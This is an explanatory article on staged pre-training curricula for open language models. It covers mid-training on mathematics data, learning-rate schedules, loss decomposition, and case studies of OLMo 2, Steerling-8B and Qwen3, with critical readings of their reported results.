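# Staged pre-training with mathematics and chain-of-thought data in open language models

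## What a staged curriculum is, and what training loss measures

A staged data curriculum is a plan for pre-training a language model in which the data mixture changes at set points. The data mixture is the share of training text that comes from each source. Many open language models now train on web pages for most of pre-training, then switch to a smaller, more selective mixture heavy in mathematics, code, questions with answers and worked reasoning.

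Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. During pre-training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a passage. An optimizer then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and this repeats over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained as an assistant. Post-training then trains the model to act as an assistant, mainly through supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

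Mid-training is the shorter stage that follows the long first stage on web text. It changes the data but keeps the next-token objective, so it counts as part of pre-training, and a base model is the model at the end of this stage. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses "curriculum" for any control over when a model is trained on which data, whether or not the data runs from easy to hard.

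### What changes between stages

Developers can change the data mixture, the learning rate, the sequence length and the text format at a stage boundary. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. The sequence length is the number of tokens the model processes as one passage. Developers usually keep it short at first because the computation needed for attention, the operation that relates tokens to each other, grows with the square of the length. The format can change from articles to questions and answers, or to chains of thought, which are the written intermediate steps that come before an answer.

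Format can matter more than its share of the tokens suggests. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese video company Bilibili, describes two 50,000-step training runs that continued from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model) and differed only in whether the data included 7% instruction data. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, was 51.21 with instruction data and 43.75 without. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it was 28.89 with and 12.81 without. Instruction data lowered the score on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, to 57.80 from 63.21. Because instruction data adds new content as well as a new format, the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of format.

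The usual order is web text, then mathematics, code and reasoning, then long documents. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 519-billion-parameter model that went through all of it:

| Stage | Tokens | Main data | Learning rate | Sequence length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 7 trillion | broad general corpus | constant | 4,096 |
| Reasoning | 1.66 trillion | filtered web text, science, reasoning tasks, synthetic text | falling | not stated separately |
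| Long context | 600 billion | long chains of thought, whole code repositories | constant | 16K, then 32K |

All four things change somewhere in that table, and several change together. This is normal, but it makes it hard to tell which change raised a score.

The amount of training in later stages varies widely. The reasoning stage of A.X K1 takes about 18% of the tokens. Bilibili's 1.9-billion-parameter model used 400 billion of its 2.8 trillion tokens, or 14%, in the final phase, which had more curated data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) puts mid-training at 5–10% of compute. Alibaba's Qwen3 has a reasoning stage of about five trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 used 500 billion tokens for long documents after 14.3 trillion tokens of earlier training, according to the table of schedules in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

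### Learning-rate schedules

Nearly every run begins with a warmup, a short period in which the learning rate climbs from zero to its peak. After that, two schedules are common. In a cosine schedule the rate follows half a cosine wave from its peak to its minimum:

$$\eta(s)=\eta_{\min}+\tfrac12(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi s}{S}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the current step and $S$ is the length of the decay. The rate falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The developer has to choose $S$ in advance.

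The other schedule, warmup-stable-decay (WSD), comes from *MiniCPM* (2024). It holds the learning rate at its peak for most of training and lowers it only in a final phase. A developer can therefore take a checkpoint from the stable phase, try several data mixtures in separate short decays, and keep the best without repeating the earlier training. *IMU-1* (2026) cites this flexibility as its reason for choosing WSD.

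When the data mixture stays the same, the choice of learning-rate schedule seems to make little difference to the final loss. Li and colleagues trained a 0.1-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens under cosine, linear and WSD schedules, and all three reached essentially the same validation loss. In the IMU-1 tests, WSD with a decay over the last 20% of training matched the cosine run's loss of 3.125, while decays of 10% and 30% ended at 3.234 and 3.172. I would not draw strong conclusions from those differences.

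Oddly, the 10% decay did worse than no decay (3.188). Every figure is a multiple of 1/64, the spacing between numbers of this size in a common 16-bit format, so rounding probably hides differences of up to about 0.01.

The loss takes a different path to that final value under WSD, staying high through the stable phase and dropping quickly once the learning rate starts to decay. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) explains this using Wen and colleagues' picture of the loss surface as a steep valley with a river running gently downhill along its floor. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the valley walls while travelling downstream. Lowering the rate lets them settle onto the floor, and the loss falls to reflect progress that the bouncing had hidden. A checkpoint from before the decay therefore looks worse than it is, so comparing it with a fully annealed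 model (one whose learning rate has come down towards zero) is unfair.

### Why the good data comes late

Developers save mathematical data for late in training partly because it is scarce. FineMath's filtered mathematical web text runs to about 10 billion tokens, which would be only about 1% of a trillion-token mixture. Later updates also partly overwrite what a model learned from early batches. Loss falls fastest during the learning-rate decay, so developers hope to use that phase for the text they care about most.

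The practice took shape in 2024. In April, *MiniCPM* described training on about a trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then lowering the rate over 20 billion tokens of pre-training text mixed with high-quality fine-tuning data. In June, Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Does your data spark joy?*, introduced "domain upsampling", which raises the share of specialised sources at the end of training. Meta's Llama 3 followed in July, with annealing runs on the training questions of GSM8K and of MATH, a set of competition problems. Walsh and colleagues trace the term "mid-training" to two 2024 sources, OpenAI and a Microsoft report on its phi models. Tu and colleagues point out that the phi-3.5 developers used the term for adding multilingual and long-document data, while the OLMo 2 developers used it for annealing on a new mixture. Domain upsampling was still in use in 2026,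 when *Jais 2*, on a family of Arabic-centred models, credited Blakeney and colleagues for the upsampling applied in the last 10% of training.

Blakeney and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. For the last 20% of training, they removed the largest, least filtered web sources, raised code from 22% to 35% and specialised sources from 7% to 35%, and filled the rest with better-filtered web text. The model scored 42.59 on MMLU and 22.97 on GSM8K, compared with 35.69 and 14.71 for a run that kept the old mixture. When they varied the length of the final phase, GSM8K kept improving up to 30% of training, the longest they tried, but MMLU peaked at 10%. They concluded that using the new mixture throughout would not make a better general model. This is an extrapolation, since they never trained on it from the start, which would also have meant repeating the specialised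 data about two and a half times.

Part of any such gain can come from the falling learning rate alone. Walsh and colleagues tested this by annealing a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint on its original first-stage mixture. Its average on a set of multiple-choice tests rose from 69.6 to 74.0, while its score on 200 GSM8K questions fell from 28.5 to 27.0, a difference of three questions. Comparing a model before and after mid-training therefore mixes the effect of the new data with that of annealing, at least on the multiple-choice tests.

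Placing curated data late in training can also fail. Li and colleagues raised the share of curated data over the last 10% of training under both WSD and cosine schedules. WSD with curated data had the best average score of the four runs, but cosine with curated data did slightly worse than plain cosine. They suspect that the learning rate at the end of the cosine schedule is too low for the model to adapt. *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) likewise found that WSD clearly outperformed cosine when the annealing data was good enough.

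Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026) give more direct evidence for that suspicion in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*. They trained a 610-million-parameter model ten times on 50 billion tokens, each time putting the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of the run. When the learning rate dropped a hundredfold at 70% of training, the best place for the code was before the drop. The same reasoning explains why annealing on GSM8K helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but not the 405-billion one. The large model's final anneal covered 40 million tokens in batches of 16 million, which is about three updates at a learning rate already close to zero.

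*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) varied both schedules at once in more than 250 runs and compared the resulting loss on mathematical text. The main model had 630 million parameters and was trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematics. If the learning rate fell throughout those 21 billion tokens, introducing the mathematics early, mixed with web text, gave a lower loss. If the rate stayed constant, training on pure mathematics at the very end was better. The lowest losses came from keeping the rate high after the mathematics entered and lowering it only over the last 10–40% of the period that contained mathematics. These comparisons do not establish a gain in benchmark accuracy.

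### What the loss measures

Pre-training loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the next token of its training text. For $N$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$,

$$L=-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A loss of 2.6 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2.6}$, about 7%, for the correct token, and a loss of 1.2 to about 30%. Validation loss applies the same formula to a fixed text that the model does not train on. Because the text stays the same, validation loss still measures the same thing when the training mixture changes.

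Both quantities are averages per token, and tokenizers cut text differently. Bits per byte removes this dependence by dividing by the length of the text in bytes, $B$:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{N\,L}{B\ln 2}$$

Li and colleagues measured 0.267 tokens per character of English for their own tokenizer and 0.244 for Baichuan 2's, another Chinese model. An English character is nearly always one byte, so a loss of 2.60 per token with the first tokenizer equals 1.00 bits per byte. A model that gave the same text the same total probability using Baichuan 2's tokenizer would have a loss of 2.84. This loss is 9% higher only because Baichuan 2's tokens are longer on average.

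Bits per byte does nothing about the mixture, however. Suppose that source $i$ supplies $N_i$ of the $N$ tokens, and let $L_i$ be the average loss on those tokens. Grouping the sum by source gives

$$L=\frac1N\sum_i N_iL_i=\sum_i w_iL_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{N_i}{N}$$

Training loss is the average of the losses on the separate sources, weighted by each source's share of the data mixture. For example, a hypothetical model might have a loss of 2.6 on web text and 1.2 on mathematics, which is often more predictable because it repeats symbols and restates quantities. With 5% mathematics, the training loss is 0.95 × 2.6 + 0.05 × 1.2 = 2.53. Raising the share to 20% lowers the loss by 0.21, to 0.80 × 2.6 + 0.20 × 1.2 = 2.32, without the model learning anything.

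If primes mark the values after the switch, the change in loss splits into two parts:

$$L'-L=\sum_i w_i'(L_i'-L_i)+\sum_i (w_i'-w_i)L_i$$

The first sum is the change in loss due to learning, and the second is the change due to the new mixture. The second can outweigh the first. If the invented model got worse on both sources, with losses rising to 2.7 and 1.3, its training loss would still fall from the original 2.53 to 2.42 on the new mixture.

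*MiniLingua* (2025), which describes a small model for European languages, shows a real curve of this kind. In the last 10% of training, high-quality data was raised to 30% of the mixture, and the loss dropped sharply. The paper attributes the drop to the new mixture, which is easier to predict. But the learning rate was also lowered to zero over the same steps, which reduces loss even on unchanged data. The training curve alone doesn't show how much of the drop came from each change.

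Reporting the loss on each source separately avoids the problem. In the constant-rate runs of *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, concentrating the mathematics at the end lowered the loss on mathematics but raised it on web text, which a single average would obscure. Even when reported by source, loss is an imperfect guide to downstream accuracy, the share of benchmark questions a model answers correctly. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment that selected training documents by quality ratings. Selecting for writing style gave the lowest perplexity (the exponential of the loss) but hardly any downstream gain over random selection.

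## OLMo 2: a short second stage that added mathematics

OLMo 2 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. Ai2 released the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints as well as the final weights, so outsiders can see what went into each stage. Early versions did badly on GSM8K compared with similar models, and the developers designed the mid-training stage partly to fix that. The 7-billion-parameter (7B) model answered 24.1% of the GSM8K questions correctly before mid-training and 67.5% after.

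### Token budgets and scores

The first stage of training for the 7B model was a single pass over 3.90 trillion tokens, 95% of them from web pages. The dedicated mathematical sources were OpenWebMath, which consists of web pages, and Algebraic Stack, which contains proofs and mathematical code. Together they supplied 24 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the total.

Walsh and colleagues then continued training on 50 billion tokens of a new mixture while lowering the learning rate linearly to zero. They did this three times from the same checkpoint, with the tokens in a different random order each time, and averaged the weights of the three models. Each run used only 1.3% as many tokens as the first stage.

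The larger models trained on more tokens in both stages. According to Ai2's announcement *OLMo 2 32B* (2025), the first stage used 5 trillion tokens for the 13B model and 6 trillion for the 32B model, with some text repeated. For each of these two models, the developers ran three anneals of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion, then averaged the four resulting models. Counting every run, mid-training made up 3.7% of all training tokens for the 7B model, 10.7% for the 13B and about 9% for the 32B.

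The learning rate had not finished decaying when the developers introduced the new mixture. They had set the 7B model's cosine schedule to reach 10% of the peak after 5 trillion tokens but stopped it at about 4 trillion, where the cosine formula gives a rate of roughly 19% of the peak. That is far above the rate at which Meta annealed its largest Llama 3 model.

These are the scores before and after mid-training:

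| Benchmark | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24.1 | 67.5 | 37.3 | 75.1 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 40.7 | 60.8 | 49.6 | 70.7 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 29.0 | 36.9 | 34.6 | 46.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 72.6 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 83.5 |
| AGIEval (admission exams) | 44.6 | 50.4 | 48.2 | 54.2 |
| MMLU | 59.8 | 63.7 | 63.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 27.4 | 31.0 | 31.2 | 35.1 |
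| HellaSwag | 81.3 | 83.8 | 84.8 | 86.4 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 81.5 |
| Average | 50.6 | 61.2 | 56.5 | 66.8 |

Every score rose, but by very different amounts. GSM8K accounts for 45% of the 7B model's average gain and DROP for another 21%. Scores on the other seven benchmarks rose by 4.6 points on average. On GSM8K, the 7B model went from well below Mistral 7B (40.1) to above Llama 3.1 8B (56.5), but remained behind Qwen2.5 7B (81.5).

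For the 32B model, the GSM8K score rose from 56.2 to 78.8 and the average from 66.3 to 73.3. That average includes a tenth benchmark, TriviaQA, so it isn't comparable with the averages in the table. With TriviaQA included, the 7B model's average rose from 53.0 to 62.9.

The GSM8K gain from mid-training shrinks with model size, from 43 points for the 7B model to 38 for the 13B and 23 for the 32B. But the larger models also had fewer wrong answers left to correct. The share of errors removed varied much less, at 57% for the 7B model, 60% for the 13B and 52% for the 32B.

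OLMo 2 also includes a 1B model, which had a single 50-billion-token anneal. After 4 trillion tokens of first-stage training, it still scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions (25% on MMLU and ARC-Challenge). After the anneal, it scored 44.3% on MMLU and 51.3% on ARC-Challenge. Walsh and colleagues suspect that very small models need text resembling the tasks before they can do better than chance on them. If so, part of this model's gain was the ability to answer questions in the benchmarks' format.

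### What Dolmino Mix 1124 contains

The mid-training data is called Dolmino Mix 1124. It is a pool of 843 billion tokens, from which the developers drew samples of three sizes:

| Source | 50B sample | 100B sample | 300B sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 47.2% | 50.2% | 51.9% |
| Mathematics | 20.8% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| FLAN (instructions with answers) | 16.6% | 16.7% | 11.3% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 7.1% | 3.6% | 4.9% |
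| Academic papers | 5.9% | 9.5% | 19.4% |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.7% |

About half of each sample is still web text, but it is filtered more strictly. One of the two filters is a classifier that scores pages from 0 to 5 for educational content. Keeping pages that scored at least 2 left about a fifth of the first-stage web text. FLAN is a collection of existing language tasks rephrased as instructions. The developers removed any FLAN document that overlapped noticeably with an evaluation question, including questions from the benchmarks' training sets.

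The mathematics pool holds only 10.7 billion tokens, so the larger samples repeat it. Walsh and colleagues report two passes for the 100-billion-token sample and four for the 300-billion-token sample, but the percentages in the table work out to about 1.6 and 3 passes.

Most of the pool, 6.5 billion tokens, is TinyGSM-MIND. It starts from TinyGSM, a set of 11 million synthetic GSM8K-style questions with short Python programs as answers. The developers kept the programs that ran and only assigned values to variables, and wrote the resulting value beside each line. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, rewrite each annotated program using prompts from MIND, a method for turning mathematical text into conversation. For example, a line that multiplies 3 by 4 and stores 12 might become a student's remark that three bags of four apples make twelve apples.

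Another 3.9 billion tokens come from synthetic textbooks that other groups had published. The developers selected the mathematical ones with a small classifier, which they trained on 10,000 web pages that GPT-4o had labeled as mathematical or not.

The remaining sources come to about 350 million tokens, only 3% of the pool, but they are the ones aimed most directly at the model's mistakes:

- TuluMath (230 million tokens) consists of problems that GPT-4o wrote for invented personas. The prompt supplies a character, such as a machine learning researcher, and asks for a problem that suits that person. GPT-4o then writes a step-by-step solution. Some problems are at grade-school level and others are much harder.
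- DolminoSynthMath (29 million tokens) has three parts. The first is 11 million tokens of arithmetic drills such as "77 * 14 = 1078". The second is 7,924 GSM8K training questions with new numbers in both question and answer, which the developers hoped would teach the model to follow the structure of a calculation and ignore the story around it. The third is a MIND-style conversation about each GSM8K training question.
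- The GSM8K training split itself adds 2.7 million tokens.
- Filtered versions of MetaMath, a set of mathematics questions, and CodeSearchNet, a set of documented code, make up the rest.

Walsh and colleagues found that the arithmetic drills greatly reduced the model's calculation mistakes in its chains of thought. None of these sources contains thinking traces, the long chains of thought that reasoning models write.

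The mixture leans towards one benchmark, GSM8K. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found that curated mathematics, such as GSM8K training questions, was far easier to recognise as OLMo 2 training text than other kinds of data. A later section examines how much the mixture's closeness to GSM8K inflates the gain on that benchmark. The improvement didn't extend equally to harder mathematics. After post-training, OLMo 2 7B scored 85.1 on GSM8K, compared with 83.8 for the post-trained Qwen2.5 7B, but on MATH it scored 32.5, compared with Qwen's 69.9.

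### Separating the data from the falling learning rate

Walsh and colleagues annealed the same 7B checkpoint on seven mixtures, each for 50 billion tokens, to separate the effect of the new data from that of the falling learning rate. They measured progress on Ai2's OLMES suite of multiple-choice tasks, a companion set of tasks where the model writes its answer, MMLU, and 200 of the 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set.

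| Annealing mixture | OLMES | Written answers | MMLU | GSM8K (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (checkpoint before annealing) | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| First-stage mixture | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Web, lightest filter | 73.5 | 64.1 | 61.9 | 24.5 |
| Web, strictest filter | 73.5 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 30.5 |
| Web, middle filter | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Middle filter + instructions | 74.2 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 46.0 |
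| Middle filter + mathematics | 75.7 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |
| Middle filter + both | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

Annealing on the old mixture added 2.0 points on MMLU as well as the 4.4 on OLMES. (The paper's text gives the MMLU gain as 20, which is a misprint.) The mixture with both mathematics and instructions added a further 1.7 on OLMES and 1.3 on MMLU. So most of the improvement on multiple-choice tests came from lowering the learning rate and would have happened without any new data.

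On GSM8K, neither the old mixture nor better web text made a clear difference, but adding mathematics took the score to 52.0.

A score on 200 questions is imprecise, however. If a model has probability $p$ of answering a randomly chosen question correctly, the standard error of its score on $n$ questions is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p=0.5$ and $n=200$, the standard error is 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 7 points in each direction. If two models with such scores had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be 5 points. Here they answered the same questions, which lowers the standard error because questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If the models disagree on 40 of the 200 questions, split about evenly, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{40}/200$, or 3.2 points.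 Gaps of five or six points between runs can therefore easily be due to chance, even before allowing for random variation in training.

By that standard, the 25-point gain from mathematics over the old mixture is clearly real. The score was lower when instructions were added to the mathematics, at 46.5 instead of 52.0, but that difference is 11 questions and may well be noise too.

Adding instruction data without any mathematics source raised the GSM8K score from 28.5 to 46.0. That gain is too large to attribute to chance, and it resembles the effect of instruction data on Bilibili's model. FLAN may include some arithmetic problems, but the more likely explanation for the gain is that the checkpoint could already do part of the mathematics and needed training in answering questions.

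The middle and strictest web mixtures already contained the GSM8K training split, yet they scored poorly, at 28.5 and 30.5. The split made up 0.003% of their tokens, about 1.5 million of 50 billion, and had no detectable effect.

The mixtures differed in more than the row labels show, because adding mathematics meant removing other data. The web-only mixtures were about 20% code, while those with mathematics or instructions had almost none. The mathematics made up about 26% of the mixture. It was mostly AutoMathText, an existing collection of mathematical text, with some OpenWebMath and MathPile, and not yet the Dolmino pool.

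Adding mathematics also raised the average on written-answer tasks by about six points, which neither better web text nor instructions did. DROP, one of the five tasks in that average, may account for much of the rise because its questions often require counting or subtracting quantities mentioned in a passage.

### Microanneals

The developers tested candidate sources with short runs they call microanneals, because a 50-billion-token run for each source would have taken too much compute. In each microanneal, they mixed a small mathematics source with a roughly equal amount of general web text and trained the finished first-stage checkpoint on the mixture, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end. Because the rate reaches zero in every run, the resulting models can be compared fairly. The 19 microanneals used 130 billion tokens in total, fewer than the three final runs of the 7B model.

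Walsh and colleagues give the results of three experiments:

| Training text | Total tokens | Web share | MMLU | GSM8K (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (checkpoint) | – | – | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Small mathematics sources, one copy | 0.58B | 65.0% | 60.1 | 63.5 |
| The same copy with more web text | 1.72B | 88.3% | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| Two copies | 0.80B | 49.3% | 60.3 | 66.0 |
| Four copies | 1.57B | 48.6% | 60.5 | 65.0 |
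| TinyGSM as annotated code | 3.17B | 47.9% | 60.4 | 25.0 |
| TinyGSM rewritten as prose | 6.40B | 52.1% | 61.4 | 65.5 |
| TinyGSM as prose, two copies | 12.6B | 51.3% | 62.1 | 70.0 |

The first experiment used a fixed set of about 200 million tokens from the small sources (TuluMath, DolminoSynthMath, MetaMath, CodeSearchNet and the GSM8K training split) and varied the share of mathematics in the mixture. The model scored 63.5 with mathematics at 35% of the mixture and 61.0 with it at about 12%, a difference of five questions. Diluting the mathematics with web text therefore seems to do little harm, at least down to about 12%.

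A run of 576 million tokens raised the GSM8K score from 28.5 to 63.5, most of the way to the finished model's score. At the batch size of the main run, this is fewer than 140 updates. A model is unlikely to learn grade-school mathematics from scratch in so few updates. Probably the first stage had already taught it most of what it needed, and the small sources taught it to write out the steps of a solution and get the arithmetic right.

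In the second experiment, the developers repeated the small sources. Two copies scored 66.0 and four copies 65.0. Walsh and colleagues conclude that some duplication helps, but their text gives the one-copy score as 61, while their table gives 63.5. Measured from 63.5, the gains are five and three questions, well within sampling error. The experiment still supports the conclusion that the model could train on this text four times without visible damage, which mattered because the pool had only 10.7 billion tokens.

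In the third experiment, the developers trained separately on two versions of TinyGSM. One consisted of Python programs with the computed values written beside each line, and the other was prose that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had made from those programs. The model trained on code scored 25.0, slightly below the starting checkpoint, and the model trained on prose scored 65.5, a difference of 81 questions out of 200.

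Part of the reason must be the format of the GSM8K evaluation, which gives the model eight worked examples in ordinary language and calls for a solution in the same style. Only about 2% of OLMo 2's first-stage text was code, so the model may also have had trouble applying what it learned from programs to these problems.

The two runs also differed in other ways. The prose run was twice as long, though the code run had produced a slight decline that a longer run would have had to reverse. More importantly, rewriting adds content as well as changing the form. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is much better at this kind of problem than the OLMo 2 checkpoint was, and its rewrites spell out reasoning that a bare list of assignments leaves implicit. The experiment shows that this text is far more useful after rewriting, but not how much of the benefit comes from the prose form itself.

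MMLU rises in every row, and most in the longest runs. Annealing on the old mixture also raised MMLU, so the gains probably come from the falling learning rate and the added web text. That explanation doesn't apply to the GSM8K results, because annealing on the old mixture left GSM8K flat.

### Averaging the runs

The three final 7B runs used the data in different orders, so they ended with slightly different weights, $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$. The released model uses their average, $(\theta_1+\theta_2+\theta_3)/3$. Averaging can work here because all three runs began at the same checkpoint and stayed close to it, so it cancels some of the differences caused by data order. It would be useless for three models trained separately from random starting points.

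Walsh and colleagues tested averaging on six candidate mixtures, which they labelled A to F:

| Mixture | OLMES, best single run | OLMES, average of three | GSM8K (200), best single run | GSM8K (200), average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75.6 | 77.0 | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| B | 75.3 | 77.3 | 73.0 | 77.0 |
| C | 76.3 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| D | 77.5 | 77.8 | 59.5 | 60.0 |
| E | 73.4 | 75.3 | 60.5 | 43.0 |
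| F | 77.1 | 77.9 | 73.5 | 74.5 |

For every mixture, the averaged model beat the best single run on OLMES, by 1.2 points on average, and did at least as well on MMLU and written answers. The benefit was less reliable on GSM8K. For mixture E, averaging lowered the score from 60.5 to 43.0, a loss of 35 questions, even though the other three measures improved. Walsh and colleagues state that averaging always equalled or beat the best run, but that is wrong for this case. The 43.0 may be a misprint. If it is real, averaging can destroy much of a newly acquired skill while general scores go up, so anyone who averages checkpoints should test the ability that the new data was meant to improve.

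For the 13B model, the developers found that including the 300-billion-token run in the average worked better than using the three 100-billion-token runs alone.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

The developers also tested whether a higher learning rate in the first stage would make the later anneal more effective. They trained the 7B model with peak rates of 3, 6, 9 and 12 × 10⁻⁴. A run at 30 × 10⁻⁴ became unstable during warmup, and they abandoned it.

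Higher learning rates gave lower loss at first, but lower rates eventually did better. The curves for 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 6 × 10⁻⁴ crossed only well after 200 billion tokens, so a shorter experiment would have wrongly suggested that the higher rate was better.

The developers then took each model after 300 billion tokens and lowered its learning rate to zero over the next 50 billion. All four settings ended at the same training loss, except that the lowest rate lagged slightly, and average OLMES scores ranged from 62.5 to 64.1. A higher rate had made the earlier training worse, but it made the anneal more effective by the same amount. This is consistent with viewing the loss surface as a river valley.

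They repeated the comparison between learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 6 × 10⁻⁴ after longer training and again found virtually no difference in loss. After 2 trillion tokens of training, they annealed both models on 100 billion tokens of high-quality text rich in mathematics. The OLMES scores were 73.8 and 73.9, but the model with the higher learning rate scored 2.8 points better on GSM8K.

This result suggests that two models with practically the same loss can differ in mathematical ability, but the evidence is thin. The 2.8-point gap presumably comes from the full test of 1,319 questions, since scores on the 200-question set can differ only by multiples of half a point. On the full test, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is up to 1.9 points, and this is a single pair of runs. Walsh and colleagues call for more study before anyone relies on the result.

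Comparing OLMo 2 with its predecessor, OLMo-0424, shows a much larger mismatch between loss and accuracy. OLMo 2 has a higher training loss throughout, yet the finished 7B model averages 61.2 on the nine benchmarks, compared with 49.8 for OLMo-0424. Mid-training can't fully explain the improvement, because OLMo 2's first-stage checkpoint already scored 59.8 on MMLU, compared with 54.3 for the finished OLMo-0424.

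Walsh and colleagues attribute the higher loss to the change in training data. The new tokenizer also has a larger vocabulary, and so probably longer tokens. Either change alone can raise the loss per token, so the two loss curves can be used to check that each run was stable, but not to rank the models.

### A later test with a different kind of model

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) applied the OLMo 2 recipe to Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs. Steerling-8B routes much of its computation through a layer of named concepts so that people can trace and adjust its output. It is also a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens in a passage instead of predicting the next one. Its mid-training therefore has a different objective from OLMo 2's, but the change of data follows the same plan.

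The first stage covered 1.2 trillion tokens, mostly web text and questions and answers generated from it, with slightly over 100 billion tokens of mathematics and code. The developers noticed only at the end that the model was weak in both. They then trained the final checkpoint on four different mixtures for 10 billion tokens each. Three of the mixtures were about half web text and included part of the Dolmino mathematics pool:

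| Mixture | Dolmino mathematics | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (checkpoint) | – | 14.0 | 29.8 | 4.9 |
| Math-heavy | 5.0B | 44.1 | 37.6 | 3.7 |
| Balanced, modelled on Dolmino Mix | 2.1B | 32.8 | 41.6 | 3.7 |
| Code-augmented | 2.0B | 32.8 | 41.6 | 5.5 |
| Code only | none | 8.6 | 30.3 | 6.1 |

The mathematics pool also worked with a different architecture and first stage, and using more of it gave a higher GSM8K score. The math-heavy mixture improved MMLU less because it left out instructions, encyclopedia articles and academic papers. Training only on code lowered GSM8K, much as the code version of TinyGSM had failed to help OLMo 2.

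Madsen and colleagues chose the code-augmented mixture because it improved every benchmark they tracked. Its advantage over the balanced mixture is doubtful. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the scores of 3.7% and 5.5% represent six and nine correct answers. The two mixtures also have identical scores to three decimal places on MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, which is very unlikely for separate runs and may be a copying error.

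As with OLMo 2, a change in the training procedure accounts for much of the improvement in general knowledge. Late in the first stage, the developers masked up to 80% of the tokens on average, and MMLU declined as the masking grew heavier. For mid-training they went back to masking about half. When they kept the heavy masking and trained on the code-augmented mixture, MMLU fell to 28.0, compared with 41.6 under the lighter masking, but GSM8K still rose to 35.5. The data therefore improved mathematics under either masking scheme, while MMLU improved only with the lighter masking.

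With the same mathematics data, the choice of web text made little difference to GSM8K scores. The score was 44.1 with real pages, 42.6 with synthetic questions and answers, and 43.1 with a blend of the two.

The full mid-training run then used 150 billion tokens, including 16 billion from the Dolmino pool, and raised MMLU to 46.4 and GSM8K to 44.4. The math-heavy mixture had reached practically the same GSM8K score with 5 billion Dolmino tokens in a run one-fifteenth as long. The full run also changed the loss functions and parts of the concept layer, and its mixture was only 11% mathematics, compared with half in the shorter run, so it is impossible to tell which of these differences limited the GSM8K score.

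## Qwen3: a five-trillion-token reasoning stage

Alibaba's Qwen3 models follow the same plan as OLMo 2 on a much larger scale. Their second stage used about 5 trillion tokens, more than OLMo 2 7B trained on in total. But Alibaba published neither the training data nor its mixture proportions, so Qwen3 is much weaker evidence about what such a stage does.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, covers eight models. Six are dense models of 0.6B to 32B parameters, which use all their parameters for every token. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion. The team trained all eight models on about 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as the previous generation, Qwen2.5.

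### The three stages

| Stage | Tokens | Data | Sequence length |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | over 30 trillion | broad text in 119 languages | 4,096 |
| Reasoning | about 5 trillion | higher-quality text, with more science, code, reasoning and synthetic data | 4,096 |
| Long context | hundreds of billions | long documents | 32,768 |

The reasoning stage raised the proportion of science, code and synthetic text, so the general stage must already have contained some of each. The team also "accelerated" the learning-rate decay during this stage, which implies that the rate was already falling. The team fitted scaling laws to predict the best learning rate and batch size for each model, but published neither the laws nor the values.

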